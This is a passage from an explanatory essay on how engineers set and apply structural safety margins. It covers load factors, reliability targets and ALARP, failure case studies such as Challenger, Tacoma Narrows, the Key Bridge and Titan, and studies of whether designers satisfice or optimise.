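Most modern structural codes replace the single factor with several. In the American version, which engineers call load and resistance factor design, a member must satisfy

φR ≥ Σγ_iQ_i

R is the member's nominal strength, and φ is a number below 1 that allows for weaker material and imperfect formulas. Each Q is one type of load, and the γ that multiplies it is larger for less predictable loads. γ is usually 1.2 for dead load, the weight of the structure itself, and 1.6 for live load, such as people, furniture and stored goods. For steel beams, φ is usually 0.9.

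With a dead load of 50 and a live load of 100, the factored load is 1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 100 = 220, so the beam needs a strength of 220/0.9 ≈ 244. The table shows how the required strength changes if the total load stays at 150 but the split is different:

| Dead load | Live load | Strength needed | Strength needed ÷ total load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 25 | 211 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 222 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 100 | 244 | 1.63 |
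| 25 | 125 | 256 | 1.70 |

A single factor of 1.63 would require 244 in every row, which is more steel than a mostly dead load needs and too little for a load that is nearly all live.

The choice of rule can change which designs are acceptable. Beam C, with a capacity of 150 kNm, exactly met the required factor of 1.5 under a load effect of 100 kNm. If dead and live load each cause half of that effect, the new rule requires (1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50)/0.9 ≈ 156 kNm. Beam C then falls short, and only D is acceptable. If dead load causes 80 kNm of the effect, the rule requires about 142 kNm and C passes.

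### Calibration to past practice

Code committees usually set these factors by calibrating them against existing designs, not by deciding how many collapses a society should accept. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe the method as combining safety factors and probability through intensive calibration studies. A committee first takes a range of typical members designed under the old code and calculates β for each one from data on loads and materials. It then picks a target close to those values and adjusts φ and the γs until new designs come close to the target for as many load combinations as possible.

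When the live load is three times the dead load, the American factors for steel give the same margin as the older American rules. For a dead load of 1 and a live load of 3, the new rule requires a strength of (1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3)/0.9 = 6.67, which is 1.67 times the total load and matches the old safety factor. The calibration studies behind the American load factors, around 1980, led to a target β of about 3 for ordinary members under dead and live load, but only about 1.75 for members that resist earthquakes. The difference mostly reflected what engineers had been building, not a decision that deaths in earthquakes matter less.

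This resembles how Simon's aspiration level adjusts with experience. A committee has little reason to raise an inherited standard if few buildings built to it have collapsed. But the committee can't tell from that record whether the standard was higher than necessary.

The basic Eurocode for structural design (EN 1990) gives a target β of 3.8 for ordinary buildings over 50 years. On the bell curve, this is a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The equivalent target for a single year is 4.7, or about 1 in 800,000. For buildings whose failure would have minor consequences, such as farm buildings that people rarely enter, the 50-year target is 3.3 (about 1 in 2,000). For those whose failure would have very serious consequences, such as grandstands, it is 4.3 (about 1 in 120,000). If the loads in the example with a factor of 2 were 50-year maximums, the first design would meet the ordinary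 target and the second would not.

EN 1990 treats β mainly as a tool for comparing designs and calibrating factors, because these probabilities do not predict how many buildings will collapse. "Failure" usually means that one member exceeds its calculated limit, and neighbouring members may then carry the load. The calculation also leaves out human error.

Code formulas may also be more cautious than they need to be, which Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub (2021) call "hidden safety". An engineer who replaces a cautious formula with a more accurate computer model, but keeps the same factors, may get a lighter structure with a lower real β, although no committee has decided to accept more risk. The paper cites studies that adjusted the factors for different steelwork formulas to make the level of safety more even.

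### Could probabilities replace safety factors?

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* sets out the case for replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure, which it presents as the only rational measure of safety. If strength and load vary, so does the ratio between them, and a single safety factor gives only the middle of that ratio's distribution. The two designs with a factor of 2 support this argument, since an engineer who looked only at the factor would consider them equally safe.

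The philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They think calculated probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. But in most applications, uncertainty prevents engineers from finding an objective probability of failure, and some dangers have no meaningful probability at all. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for those dangers. Hansson took a similar position in *Safe Design* (2006), where he treats safe design as a way to cope with such hazards as well as to reduce estimated probabilities.

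Even when a failure probability seems available, it can depend heavily on an assumption nobody can check. Suppose the load on the first design (β = 4) follows a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for the highest wind or flood in a period. The Gumbel curve has a fatter tail than the bell curve, so with the same mean and standard deviation, the failure probability rises from about 0.00003 to about 0.0005, some 15 times as high. An engineer with 30 years of measurements would have trouble telling the two curves apart, because they differ most at loads she has never recorded.

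Mistakes can matter even more. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an error has halved the strength of the first design. With that error, its mean strength is 100, the same as the mean load, so it fails about half the time. This adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the failure probability, again far more than the calculated 0.00003. Reducing the calculated figure to one in a million would barely change the total.

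Zipay and colleagues insist that a safety factor is not meant to protect against such mistakes. In their account, it covers loads above the limit load, the additional bending that these loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. For example, the Space Shuttle's rules let analysts assume a thickness up to 10% above the minimum on the drawing. In their view, the factor does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in material strength or manufacturing faults. If the extra strength saves a structure with misdrilled holes, they call that "serendipitous".

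But Zipay and colleagues say that engineers can't fully anticipate every load in a vehicle's life, and that the factor provides strength for the ones they miss. This is close to Doorn and Hansson's argument that some dangers have no meaningful probability. The two sides still differ on how far a designer may rely on the factor. A fitting that can carry 300 kN will hold 250 kN whether the additional 50 kN comes from a storm or from an arithmetic mistake. But an engineer who plans to use the factor to make up for careless analysis leaves less of the strength that she may need for the storm. She should therefore analyse the structure as if the factor gave no protection against error, even though it gives some.

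The factor also gives only limited protection against unknown dangers. A factor of 1.5 is enough for an unforeseen load 40% above the limit load, but not for one twice the limit load. Nobody can calculate the factor needed for an unknown danger, so engineers have to base it on experience with similar structures. That experience may not apply to a new kind of structure, as some bridge collapses have shown.

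Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They regard a safety factor rule as a method for making decisions, not as the criterion that makes a decision right. The probability of failure could therefore be what matters, while the factor could still be a good way to choose when the data are incomplete. They think people use such rules partly for their simplicity and partly because they can't, or won't, wait for better information. Simon defended satisficing on similar grounds.

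In principle, engineers could also use their judgement to estimate the probabilities of poorly understood dangers, and update the estimates as evidence arrives. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder thinks that this Bayesian approach should be able to deal with every uncertainty, but notes that present practice still uses other safety concepts. One is robustness, which means that a structure should survive the loss of a part, whatever the cause.

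Regulators have mostly kept safety factors. According to NASA's standard, experience has shown fixed factors to be adequate, and projects need case-by-case approval to use probabilities instead. Muller and Schmid expected in the 1970s that engineers would use reliability methods more widely but would still need some safety factor. Load and resistance factors have since offered a compromise, in which committees use probabilities to set the factors that designers apply.

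### Prescriptive codes, performance codes and "reasonably practicable"

A prescriptive code limits the means a designer may use, while a performance code sets only the required result. The US rule for hoists on building sites does both. It requires a friction-driven hoist to have at least three ropes, each at least half an inch thick. It also requires emergency brakes that can stop and hold the fully loaded car at the speed at which the overspeed device triggers them, but leaves the design of the brakes to the manufacturer. The requirement for the overhead cover on a personnel hoist falls in between, since it specifies 2-inch planking or ¾-inch plywood but also allows another solid material of equivalent strength.

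An inspector can check a prescriptive rule with a tape measure, and a small firm can follow it without an expert, but the rule can exclude a better design that its writers never thought of. A performance rule allows the better design, but someone has to prove that it achieves the required result, which may take expensive tests or a computer model that few people can review. England's building regulations are meant to combine the benefits of both. They set the required results in general terms, for example that a building must carry its loads safely to the ground, and the government publishes guidance with detailed solutions that normally meet the requirements. A designer can copy one of these solutions or show that another design meets the requirements.

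A designer can satisfice under either kind of code, because each lets her stop once she meets the requirement. British health and safety law goes further. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most a worker should ordinarily face, but an employer well below that level must still take further precautions if they are reasonably practicable.

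Suppose a machine that will run for 25 years has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a worker each year, and a guard would reduce this to 1 in 50,000. The guard would prevent 0.00008 × 25 = 0.002 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure that British government departments use, the guard is worth £4,000.

An employer who only has to keep the risk at or below 1 in 10,000 doesn't have to buy the guard, whatever it costs. An employer who weighs costs against benefits, like Schmidtz's cost-counting optimiser, buys it if it costs less than £4,000. Under ALARP, the employer would probably have to buy it at £6,000 too, since one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. At £50,000, more than 12 times the benefit, the employer could refuse. The law sets no exact multiple, so cases in between require judgement.

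The ALARP rule can also reopen a question that a fixed threshold would have settled. If a new type of guard comes on the market for £1,000, the employer has to consider it, even if the machine was acceptable without it the year before. The rule doesn't require the safest possible machine, because cost still sets a limit. For familiar hazards, it works more like an ordinary code, because the Health and Safety Executive normally expects employers to follow established good practice, and those who do rarely have to calculate anything.

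## What happens when the accepted level is wrong or the margin is used up?

A designer who stops once she meets the requirement relies on the people who wrote it. Her design can comply with every rule and still fail because the required level is too low, the real load outgrows the assumed one, or nobody checked for that kind of failure. People can also let the margin shrink once the design is in use. The required number was not the main problem in any of the four failures below.

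### Challenger's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joint. The designers expected no damage to these rings, but engineers who inspected the boosters after earlier flights had found that hot gas sometimes eroded a ring or blew past it.

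On an earlier flight, 51-C, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials reviewing Challenger's readiness to fly concluded that the rings had a safety factor of three.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explained why this misused the term. He imagined a bridge whose beams are strong enough for three times the expected load. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a factor of three, because the beams were not supposed to crack. A safety factor compares strength with load in a structure that is working as its designers intended, and the rings were not working as intended.

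The factor of three also depended on erosion on the next flight resembling erosion on the last. NASA predicted erosion with a formula in which it grew with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, not from an understanding of the process. Some measurements were twice what the formula predicted and others half. A predicted erosion of one-third of the radius could therefore turn out to be two-thirds, which cuts the factor from 3 to 1.5 before counting other uncertainties. Erosion depth was also an incomplete measure of the danger, since gas had blown past rings with little or no erosion. On the morning of the launch the air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber seals a gap more slowly.

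Officials also treated the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. If the chance of losing one were 1 in 100 per flight, roughly what the working engineers estimated, 24 straight successes would still have a 79% probability (0.99²⁴). Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Even at that rate, the probability of 24 straight successes would be 38%. The flight record therefore couldn't support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

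The shuttle's main engines did not cause the accident, but Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for them. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the operating time that NASA wanted to certify. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When inspectors found cracks in the blades of one fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for such blades at 1,375 seconds. Some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. A safety factor of two would have limited the blades to 575 seconds, but the new limit gave a factor of 1,150/1,375, or about 0.84.

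NASA then counted only a broken blade as a failure. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades but no broken ones, so the safety factor by this definition was about 2.2, although the blades were no stronger than before. Feynman granted that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

The original standard for the seals, which allowed no erosion, was sound, but NASA's officials lowered it when the hardware didn't meet it. Simon's aspiration level also falls when a search finds nothing acceptable. That is sensible for someone selling a house, but lowering the standard for the seals didn't make the hardware any safer. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its report "An Accident Rooted in History".

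### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell four months later. Its main span of 2,800 feet was the third longest in the world, but it carried only two lanes of traffic, so its deck was unusually narrow. It was also unusually shallow:

| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Deck width (ft) | Depth of girder or truss (ft) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
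| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 31 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 |

State engineers first proposed trusses 25 feet deep for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer of suspension bridges, replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which cut the estimated cost from about $11 million to about $8 million. He held that the weight of the cables and deck steadies a long suspension bridge, so the deck needs little stiffness of its own. He was right about traffic and the steady push of the wind. The designers had allowed for a wind of about 120 miles per hour, and the bridge fell in one of about 42. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so the steady push that day was about (42/120)² = 0.12 of the design value, which gave the bridge a safety factor of about eight against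 steady wind.

The wind destroyed the bridge by making the deck twist. Each twist changed how the air flowed around the solid girders, which pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning. A structure also loses some energy in every cycle, through friction for example. Below a certain wind speed the twisting dies away, but above it the wind supplies more energy than the structure loses and the twisting grows.

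Extra strength gives little protection against twisting that grows with each cycle. Suppose that each cycle lasts five seconds and makes the twist 2% larger. After 100 cycles, or about eight minutes, the twist is seven times as large. A deck that could survive twice as much twisting would last only another 35 cycles, about three minutes. The twist at Tacoma Narrows grew less regularly, and the deck twisted for about an hour before it broke up. The remedy was a stiffer deck with a different shape. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep.

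The engineers who investigated the collapse for the US government found that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered. It failed through wind-driven motion, which its designers had missed. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and some engineers then had stiffened their decks against it. Later bridges were heavier and wider, and designers stopped treating wind-driven motion as a danger. The deck at Tacoma had been moving in visible waves since construction, and a professor at the University of Washington was testing models of possible remedies when the bridge fell.

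### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

Paul Sibly, in a 1977 doctoral thesis, studied failures that occur when engineers extend an existing design to new situations. He examined four types of large metal bridge. The engineer Henry Petroski, who took up the work in American Scientist, described how Sibly and his adviser A. C. Walker went on to look for a pattern in the collapses. The dates are about thirty years apart, and the box-girder failures of 1970 continue the series:

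| Bridge | Year | Years since the last | Type | Main neglected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | – | Cast-iron girder with tie rods | Instability of the girder (still disputed) |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 | Wrought-iron truss on tall piers | Sideways wind load |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 | Steel cantilever | Buckling, with the bridge's own weight underestimated |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | 33 | Suspension | Wind-driven twisting |
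| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates |

In each case, engineers had used a type of bridge successfully and then made it longer, lighter or more slender. An effect too small to matter in the earlier bridges then determined whether the new one stood. The box girders fit this account. Firth's *Learning from history* describes them as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s and was being used by many designers. The two collapses, both during construction, killed 35 people in Melbourne and four in Wales.

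Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* raises the possibility that the regular interval between collapses is a coincidence. Coincidence would be a poor explanation if the list of collapses were complete. Evenly spaced collapses between 1847 and 1970 would have occurred in about 1878, 1908 and 1939, and the actual collapses occurred within about a year and a half of those dates. Three collapses at random times would match that closely only about once in 11,000 tries.

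But the list is selective. It leaves out the Ashtabula bridge in Ohio, whose collapse in 1876 killed about 90 people, and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, whose collapse in 1967 killed 46. Suppose there were 20 notable collapses at random times in the period, and a historian could choose any three that fitted. The chance of finding a match as close as the real one would be about 1 in 20, and higher if the historian could also choose the first and last dates. Sibly and Walker made their choices because they were interested in new types of bridge, but nobody fixed the criteria before seeing the dates.

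The forecasts are no stronger as evidence for the cycle. In the 1990s Petroski suggested that the next failure, around 2000, might be a cable-stayed bridge. His later article, *Past and Future Failures* (2004), gives footbridges as the latest example. The best-known case, London's Millennium Bridge, swayed alarmingly under crowds in 2000 and closed after two days, but it didn't collapse. It fits the cycle only if it counts as the same kind of failure as the earlier ones.

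The mechanism doesn't depend on the interval. In five well-documented cases, engineers stretched a successful type of design until an effect they had neglected governed. These cases are reasonable evidence that this happens repeatedly, but they provide little evidence of when it will happen next or how often engineers stretch a design without trouble.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main spans fell, killing six highway workers. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the power loss to a loose wire.

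Engineers had designed the bridge to a 1969 code that did not mention ship collisions. They still put crushable fenders around the two main piers and added four concrete-filled cylinders, called dolphins, to deflect ships. In 1980, three years after the bridge opened, a 390-foot container ship lost its steering and hit the pier that the Dali later destroyed. The fender stopped the ship. The owner repaired the minor damage and rebuilt the fender to the original specification.

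The Dali was about ten times as heavy as that ship, so at the same speed it had about ten times the kinetic energy. It was 984 feet long, whereas the largest container ships were about 700 feet long when the bridge opened. The pier could resist a sideways force of 5,509 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), but the NTSB estimated that the Dali hit it with more than four times that force, which puts the pier's safety factor below 0.25. The Dali also missed the dolphins.

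After the collapse, the NTSB calculated the risk that had existed beforehand, using a method that the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) had published in 1991. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) gives the formula, which engineers apply to each pier and each class of ship and then add up:

annual frequency of collapse = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

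N is the number of ships that pass each year, PA the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier, and PC the probability that the hit brings down the bridge. PF adjusts for anything that shields the pier. Ships too small to break the pier add almost nothing to the risk of collapse, even in large numbers, because their PC is close to zero. When larger ships start using the channel, PC rises even if the bridge and the channel don't change.

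The Key Bridge's calculated risk of collapse was 0.002921 a year, or about 1 in 340. That is about 29 times AASHTO's limit of 0.0001 for a bridge of its importance, and nearly three times the 0.001 limit for less important bridges. With the 3,775 ship passages recorded in 2023, the risk was roughly 1 in 1.3 million per passage. Over 50 years of the same traffic, this adds up to a 14% chance of collapse, compared with 0.5% for a bridge exactly at the 0.0001 limit. One collapse can't confirm a figure of 1 in 340, and the NTSB stresses that exceeding the limit does not make a collapse certain.

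Federal rules apply the limit to new bridges on the national highway system. For bridges designed before 1991, AASHTO only recommends the calculation, and the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done it. The bridge still received satisfactory inspections in 2021 and 2023, because inspectors check the condition of a bridge and its protection, not whether ships have become too large for them. Members of the port's safety committee, which included the owner, had discussed larger ships since 2006, but no action followed.

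The bridge's owner blames the ship alone. According to CBS News, it said that the federal government had approved the bridge and that the bridge complied with its permits. That may be true, and it is consistent with the NTSB's finding that the lack of protection contributed to the collapse, because the permits reflected the requirements of the 1970s. The bridge failed because the load its designers assumed had become far too small, and nobody had a duty to revise that assumption.

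### The Titan submersible

The US company OceanGate used the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023 its hull imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard. Most submersibles that dive so deep have spherical metal hulls. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, which could hold more people, but engineers had little experience of how such a hull behaves under repeated deep dives.

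Owners of passenger submersibles usually have them classed, which means that an independent classification society reviews the drawings, inspects the construction and witnesses the pressure tests. OceanGate chose not to, and argued publicly in 2019 that classification would slow innovation and do little about operators' mistakes, which it blamed for most accidents.

In the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (August 2025), the board considered the accident preventable. According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the board named OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main factors. PortNews, a shipping news service, reports that the hull was not certified, that OceanGate did not investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives, and that off-season storage outdoors had probably weakened the hull.

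OceanGate had its own safety standard, which relied on hull sensors that measured strain (how much the material stretches or shortens) and detected the sound of breaking fibres. An undamaged hull should show nearly the same strain at the same depth on every dive, so a lasting change suggests damage. As the Titan came up from a dive in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and later strain readings differed from earlier ones, but OceanGate kept diving. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists the company's flawed analysis of the sensor data and its inadequate engineering process among the safety issues.

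A successful dive could not show that OceanGate's hull had any margin left, just as a shuttle's safe return could not show that its seals were sound. The company failed partly because it lacked the will to act on warnings, and partly because it had no standard that anyone else could enforce. At NASA, outside investigators could compare the officials' conduct with the agency's own rules. OceanGate wrote the test, interpreted the results and decided when to stop diving itself.

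OceanGate's complaint about innovation is partly fair, since rules written for steel and titanium may not suit carbon fibre. Jason Neubauer, the board's chairman, accepted part of it in *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025), where he called for stronger oversight but also for "clear options" for operators whose ideas fall outside existing rules. Still, a new material is a reason for more independent testing, because there is less experience to show which requirements are enough. The NTSB found US regulations and voluntary guidance for such vessels insufficient, so even an operator who met them would have had weak grounds for doing no more.

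### Who maintains the standard?

Satisficing lets a designer stop searching, but someone else has to keep checking whether the standard still fits. A standard based on experience has to change when ships get larger, a type of bridge becomes more slender, or a seal that shouldn't erode does. A designer who has met the requirement has little reason to look for such changes and may no longer be working on the structure.

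Standards can be slow to change. In 1980 a ship hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, and 35 people died. The NTSB asked for standards on protecting piers, but AASHTO did not publish its first guide until 1991, and that guide left the protection of older bridges to their owners' discretion.

An owner who weighed costs against benefits might have protected the Key Bridge without any rule. Rebuilding it will cost at least $4.3 billion, so protection that cut the annual risk from 0.0029 to 0.0001 would have saved, on average, 0.0028 × $4.3 billion, or about $12 million a year, without counting deaths or lost trade. The Delaware Memorial Bridge's new protection, eight dolphins each 80 feet across, cost between $90 million and $100 million, so a similar system might have paid for itself in about eight years, though the NTSB cautions that costs at one bridge don't carry over directly to another.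 This calculation requires current ship traffic figures, and an owner who had them could simply have compared the risk with AASHTO's limit. Either method would have revealed the problem only if the owner had updated those figures.

These four cases can't show how often meeting the requirement is enough, because investigators rarely write reports on structures that stand. The NTSB's review of other bridges is a better test. It identified 68 older bridges whose risk from large ships was unknown and asked their owners to calculate it. By 25 November 2025, the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4* listed 22 bridges below the risk limit, 14 above it and 32 still awaiting results. The NTSB did not verify the owners' calculations. More than half of the 36 bridges with results met a standard that their designers had probably never used. The 14 above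 the limit include both spans of Maryland's Bay Bridge, which has the same owner as the Key Bridge.

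## Do practising engineers meet requirements or optimise?

Since Simon made his claim about engineers, researchers have recorded engineers designing and measured how much unused strength finished designs have. In the recordings, engineers mostly settle early on one workable idea. The measurements are harder to interpret, because removing unused steel may cost more than the steel is worth.

### Engineers thinking aloud

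Ullman, Dietterich and Stauffer (1988), in *A Model of the Mechanical Design Process Based on Empirical Data*, gave each of five mechanical engineers one of two realistic design problems and recorded them thinking aloud for six to ten hours. Two engineers designed a plastic case and electrical contacts for the three batteries of a computer's clock. The other three designed a machine to dip both sides of an aluminium plate in a chemical bath. The researchers divided 204 minutes of the recordings into "episodes", stretches of about a minute in which an engineer pursues one small goal, such as choosing the diameter of a shaft.

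The engineers compared alternatives only within an episode, usually accepted one by its end, and built the rest of the design on it. Ullman and colleagues call them "satisficers, not optimizers" because they did not work out several whole designs and choose the best. When a design ran into trouble, the engineers usually patched it. One finished his concept in under half an hour and then spent about two hours patching a poor early decision. He would have done better to abandon it much sooner, but he became less likely to do so the more time he spent on it.

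By the detailed stage, only 11% of the constraints the engineers used came from the problem statement. Another 53% followed from their own earlier decisions, and they had added the remaining 36% from experience. One engineer, for example, ruled out adhesives because he found them messy. An engineer who stops when a design meets the requirements is therefore relying partly on requirements she set herself.

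The battery problem offers a rough check on whether the engineers weighed the cost of further search against its benefits. The brief called for 50,000 cases a month for three years, or 1.8 million in all, so saving one cent on each would have been worth $18,000, enough to pay for many hours of looking at alternatives. Yet one engineer put the contacts at the ends of the batteries and mentioned the sides without pursuing the idea, while the other considered only the sides. This is weak evidence that they did not weigh the cost, because nobody was going to make the cases and the engineers did not normally design such products.

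In *Satisficing in engineering design*, Ball, Maskill and Ormerod (1998) gave six professional electronic engineers an unfamiliar integrated-circuit problem and recorded what they said as they worked. The engineers did not search for alternatives and stuck with early ideas even when these showed deficiencies. When they did consider competing options, they assessed them only superficially. Ball and colleagues accept that low motivation and limited working memory sometimes play a part, but they think the main cause is that recognising a familiar solution inhibits the recall of others.

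If they are right, these engineers didn't consider alternatives because none came to mind, not because they had decided that further search wasn't worthwhile or that they already had as much quality as they wanted. "Satisficing" may even be too generous a word, because Simon's satisficer rejects a design that falls short of her standard, and some of these engineers kept designs that were already in trouble.

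*Expertise in design* (Cross, 2004) reviews similar findings for architects, software designers and electronics students working on real final-year projects. Cross regards attachment to an early concept as normal among experts, and suggests that good designers may simply have good first ideas or be skilled at repairing them. Attachment can still lead to worse designs. In one study he describes, engineers who generated one or very few concepts produced poor designs, but so did those who generated many, because they spent their time organising the options instead of evaluating and improving them. The best designers explored a moderate number. Most of these studies recorded only a handful of people, so they can show that the behaviour is common but not how common it is.

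### How much of their strength do steel beams use?

Finished buildings provide much larger samples. For *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, Moynihan and Allwood (2014) obtained the designs of 23 typical steel-framed buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing, from three leading UK engineering firms. They calculated each beam's utilisation ratio, the share of its permitted capacity in use, for up to six checks, including bending, shear and deflection. They took the highest result as the beam's ratio because the beam would fail that check first.

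The average utilisation ratio was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass, because heavier beams tended to have higher ratios. Individual buildings averaged between 0.15 and 0.90. About 39% of beams were at or below 0.2, so they could have carried at least five times their design load and still passed. Only 18% were above 0.8. This unused capacity comes on top of the safety margin in the code. If a code requires a safety factor of 1.5, a beam with a utilisation of 0.40 has an actual factor of 1.5/0.40 = 3.75.

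Moynihan and Allwood had data on 12,787 beams but left out 2,657, most of them because their ratios were above 1. They assumed that engineers had later replaced these with stronger beams, but did not know which ones. Many of the replacements probably had high ratios, so leaving them out lowers the average. But even if every omitted beam had ended up at 0.9, the average would rise only to about 0.5.

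Part of the gap is unavoidable, because suppliers sell beams in fixed sizes. On average, each size has 85% of the capacity of the next one up. An engineer who always chose the lightest passing beam would therefore have ratios mostly between 0.85 and 1, and an average of about 0.9 should be possible. Moynihan and Allwood estimate that raising the average from 0.54 to 0.90 would remove 36% of the steel in the beams. They acknowledge that this estimate simplifies by assuming that mass falls in proportion to capacity. In the earlier example, beam D had a ratio of 0.71, so by that assumption 29% of its steel was surplus, but replacing it with beam C saved only 22% (10 of its 46 kg per metre).

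Moynihan and Allwood name "rationalisation" as the main reason for the low ratios. The engineer works out the size needed for the most heavily loaded beam and repeats it for its neighbours, most of which could be lighter. In a typical building, the five most common sizes made up 78% of the beams, and neighbouring beams of the same size often had very different ratios. In interviews, engineers said they repeated sizes to get cheaper bulk orders, avoid mix-ups on site and speed up construction. Saving labour has become more important since the 1960s. One estimate cited by Moynihan and Allwood is that the ratio of fabrication labour costs to steel costs in the UK rose from 1 in 1960 to 2.88 in 1990.

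### Satisficing on steel, minimising cost

The four beams from the first section show how rationalisation can make sense. Suppose a floor needs 30 four-metre beams. Ten carry a load effect of 140 kNm, which beam D can just take with the required factor of 1.5. The other 20 carry only 50 kNm, so beam A would be enough for them. Using D everywhere adds 21 kg per metre to each of those 20 beams, or 1,680 kg in all, which costs €3,360 at €2 a kilogram.

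If a second beam size would add €4,000 in design time, ordering and sorting on site, using D everywhere is cheapest. The average utilisation is then 0.57, close to the 0.54 that Moynihan and Allwood measured by mass. If better software and automated fabrication cut the cost of a second size to €2,000, a mixture of A and D is cheapest, and the average rises to 0.89. The engineer minimises cost in both cases, but someone who looked only at the steel would think she was satisficing in the first case and optimising in the second.

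People can therefore satisfice on one quantity while minimising another. This engineer treats strength as a threshold, cares about mass only because it affects cost, and minimises total cost. Another engineer might minimise her own working hours and accept any cost within the client's budget. Both can produce the same floor, so researchers have to ask which quantities the designer treated as thresholds and which, if any, she tried to minimise.

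The measured slack also looks too large for careful cost minimisation. Moynihan and Allwood found two published rules of thumb for how much extra weight can be added before repeating sizes stops saving money. One puts the limit at 5–10% and the other at 20%, both without justification. The buildings exceeded both limits, and most of their designers were surprised that the ratios were so low. If they had weighed the extra steel against the saved labour, they would have had some idea of how much there was.

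### Do engineers stop at 0.8?

A later study from the same research group disputes the explanation. In *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018) recalculated the floor beams of 27 real buildings with design software. They found that 36% of the steel was unused, although about a quarter of this was in ties, trimmers and edge beams that engineers often can't make lighter. The number of beams peaked at a ratio of 0.8 and dropped sharply above it. If engineers were trying to use as little steel as possible, the ratios should cluster between 0.85 and 1.

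Dunant and colleagues argue that if rationalisation caused the slack, buildings with more varied beams should have lower utilisation, because one repeated size would fit fewer of them. None of their four measures of regularity was correlated with utilisation, and neither was a building's cost per square metre. Fabricators also told them that bulk discounts were small, because machines now do most of the work. They conclude that engineers design defensively, leaving spare capacity in case the client or architect changes the requirements.

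Their evidence against rationalisation is weaker than it seems. With only 27 buildings, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. The measures of a building's regularity are also based on the mix of beam sizes its engineers chose. If engineers simplified a complicated building by repeating a few sizes, it would count as regular, so the measures can't easily detect the practice they are meant to test.

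Beams designed with software that models the whole frame had a mean ratio of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for other beams. This suggests that engineers leave some slack only because checking more sizes by hand takes time. However, all 11 buildings designed with such software were educational and dated from 2012 or later, while most of the other 16 were commercial and many were older, so part of the difference may come from building type and age. Even with the software, engineers left about a quarter of the permitted capacity unused, although changing a beam in a computer model takes very little time.

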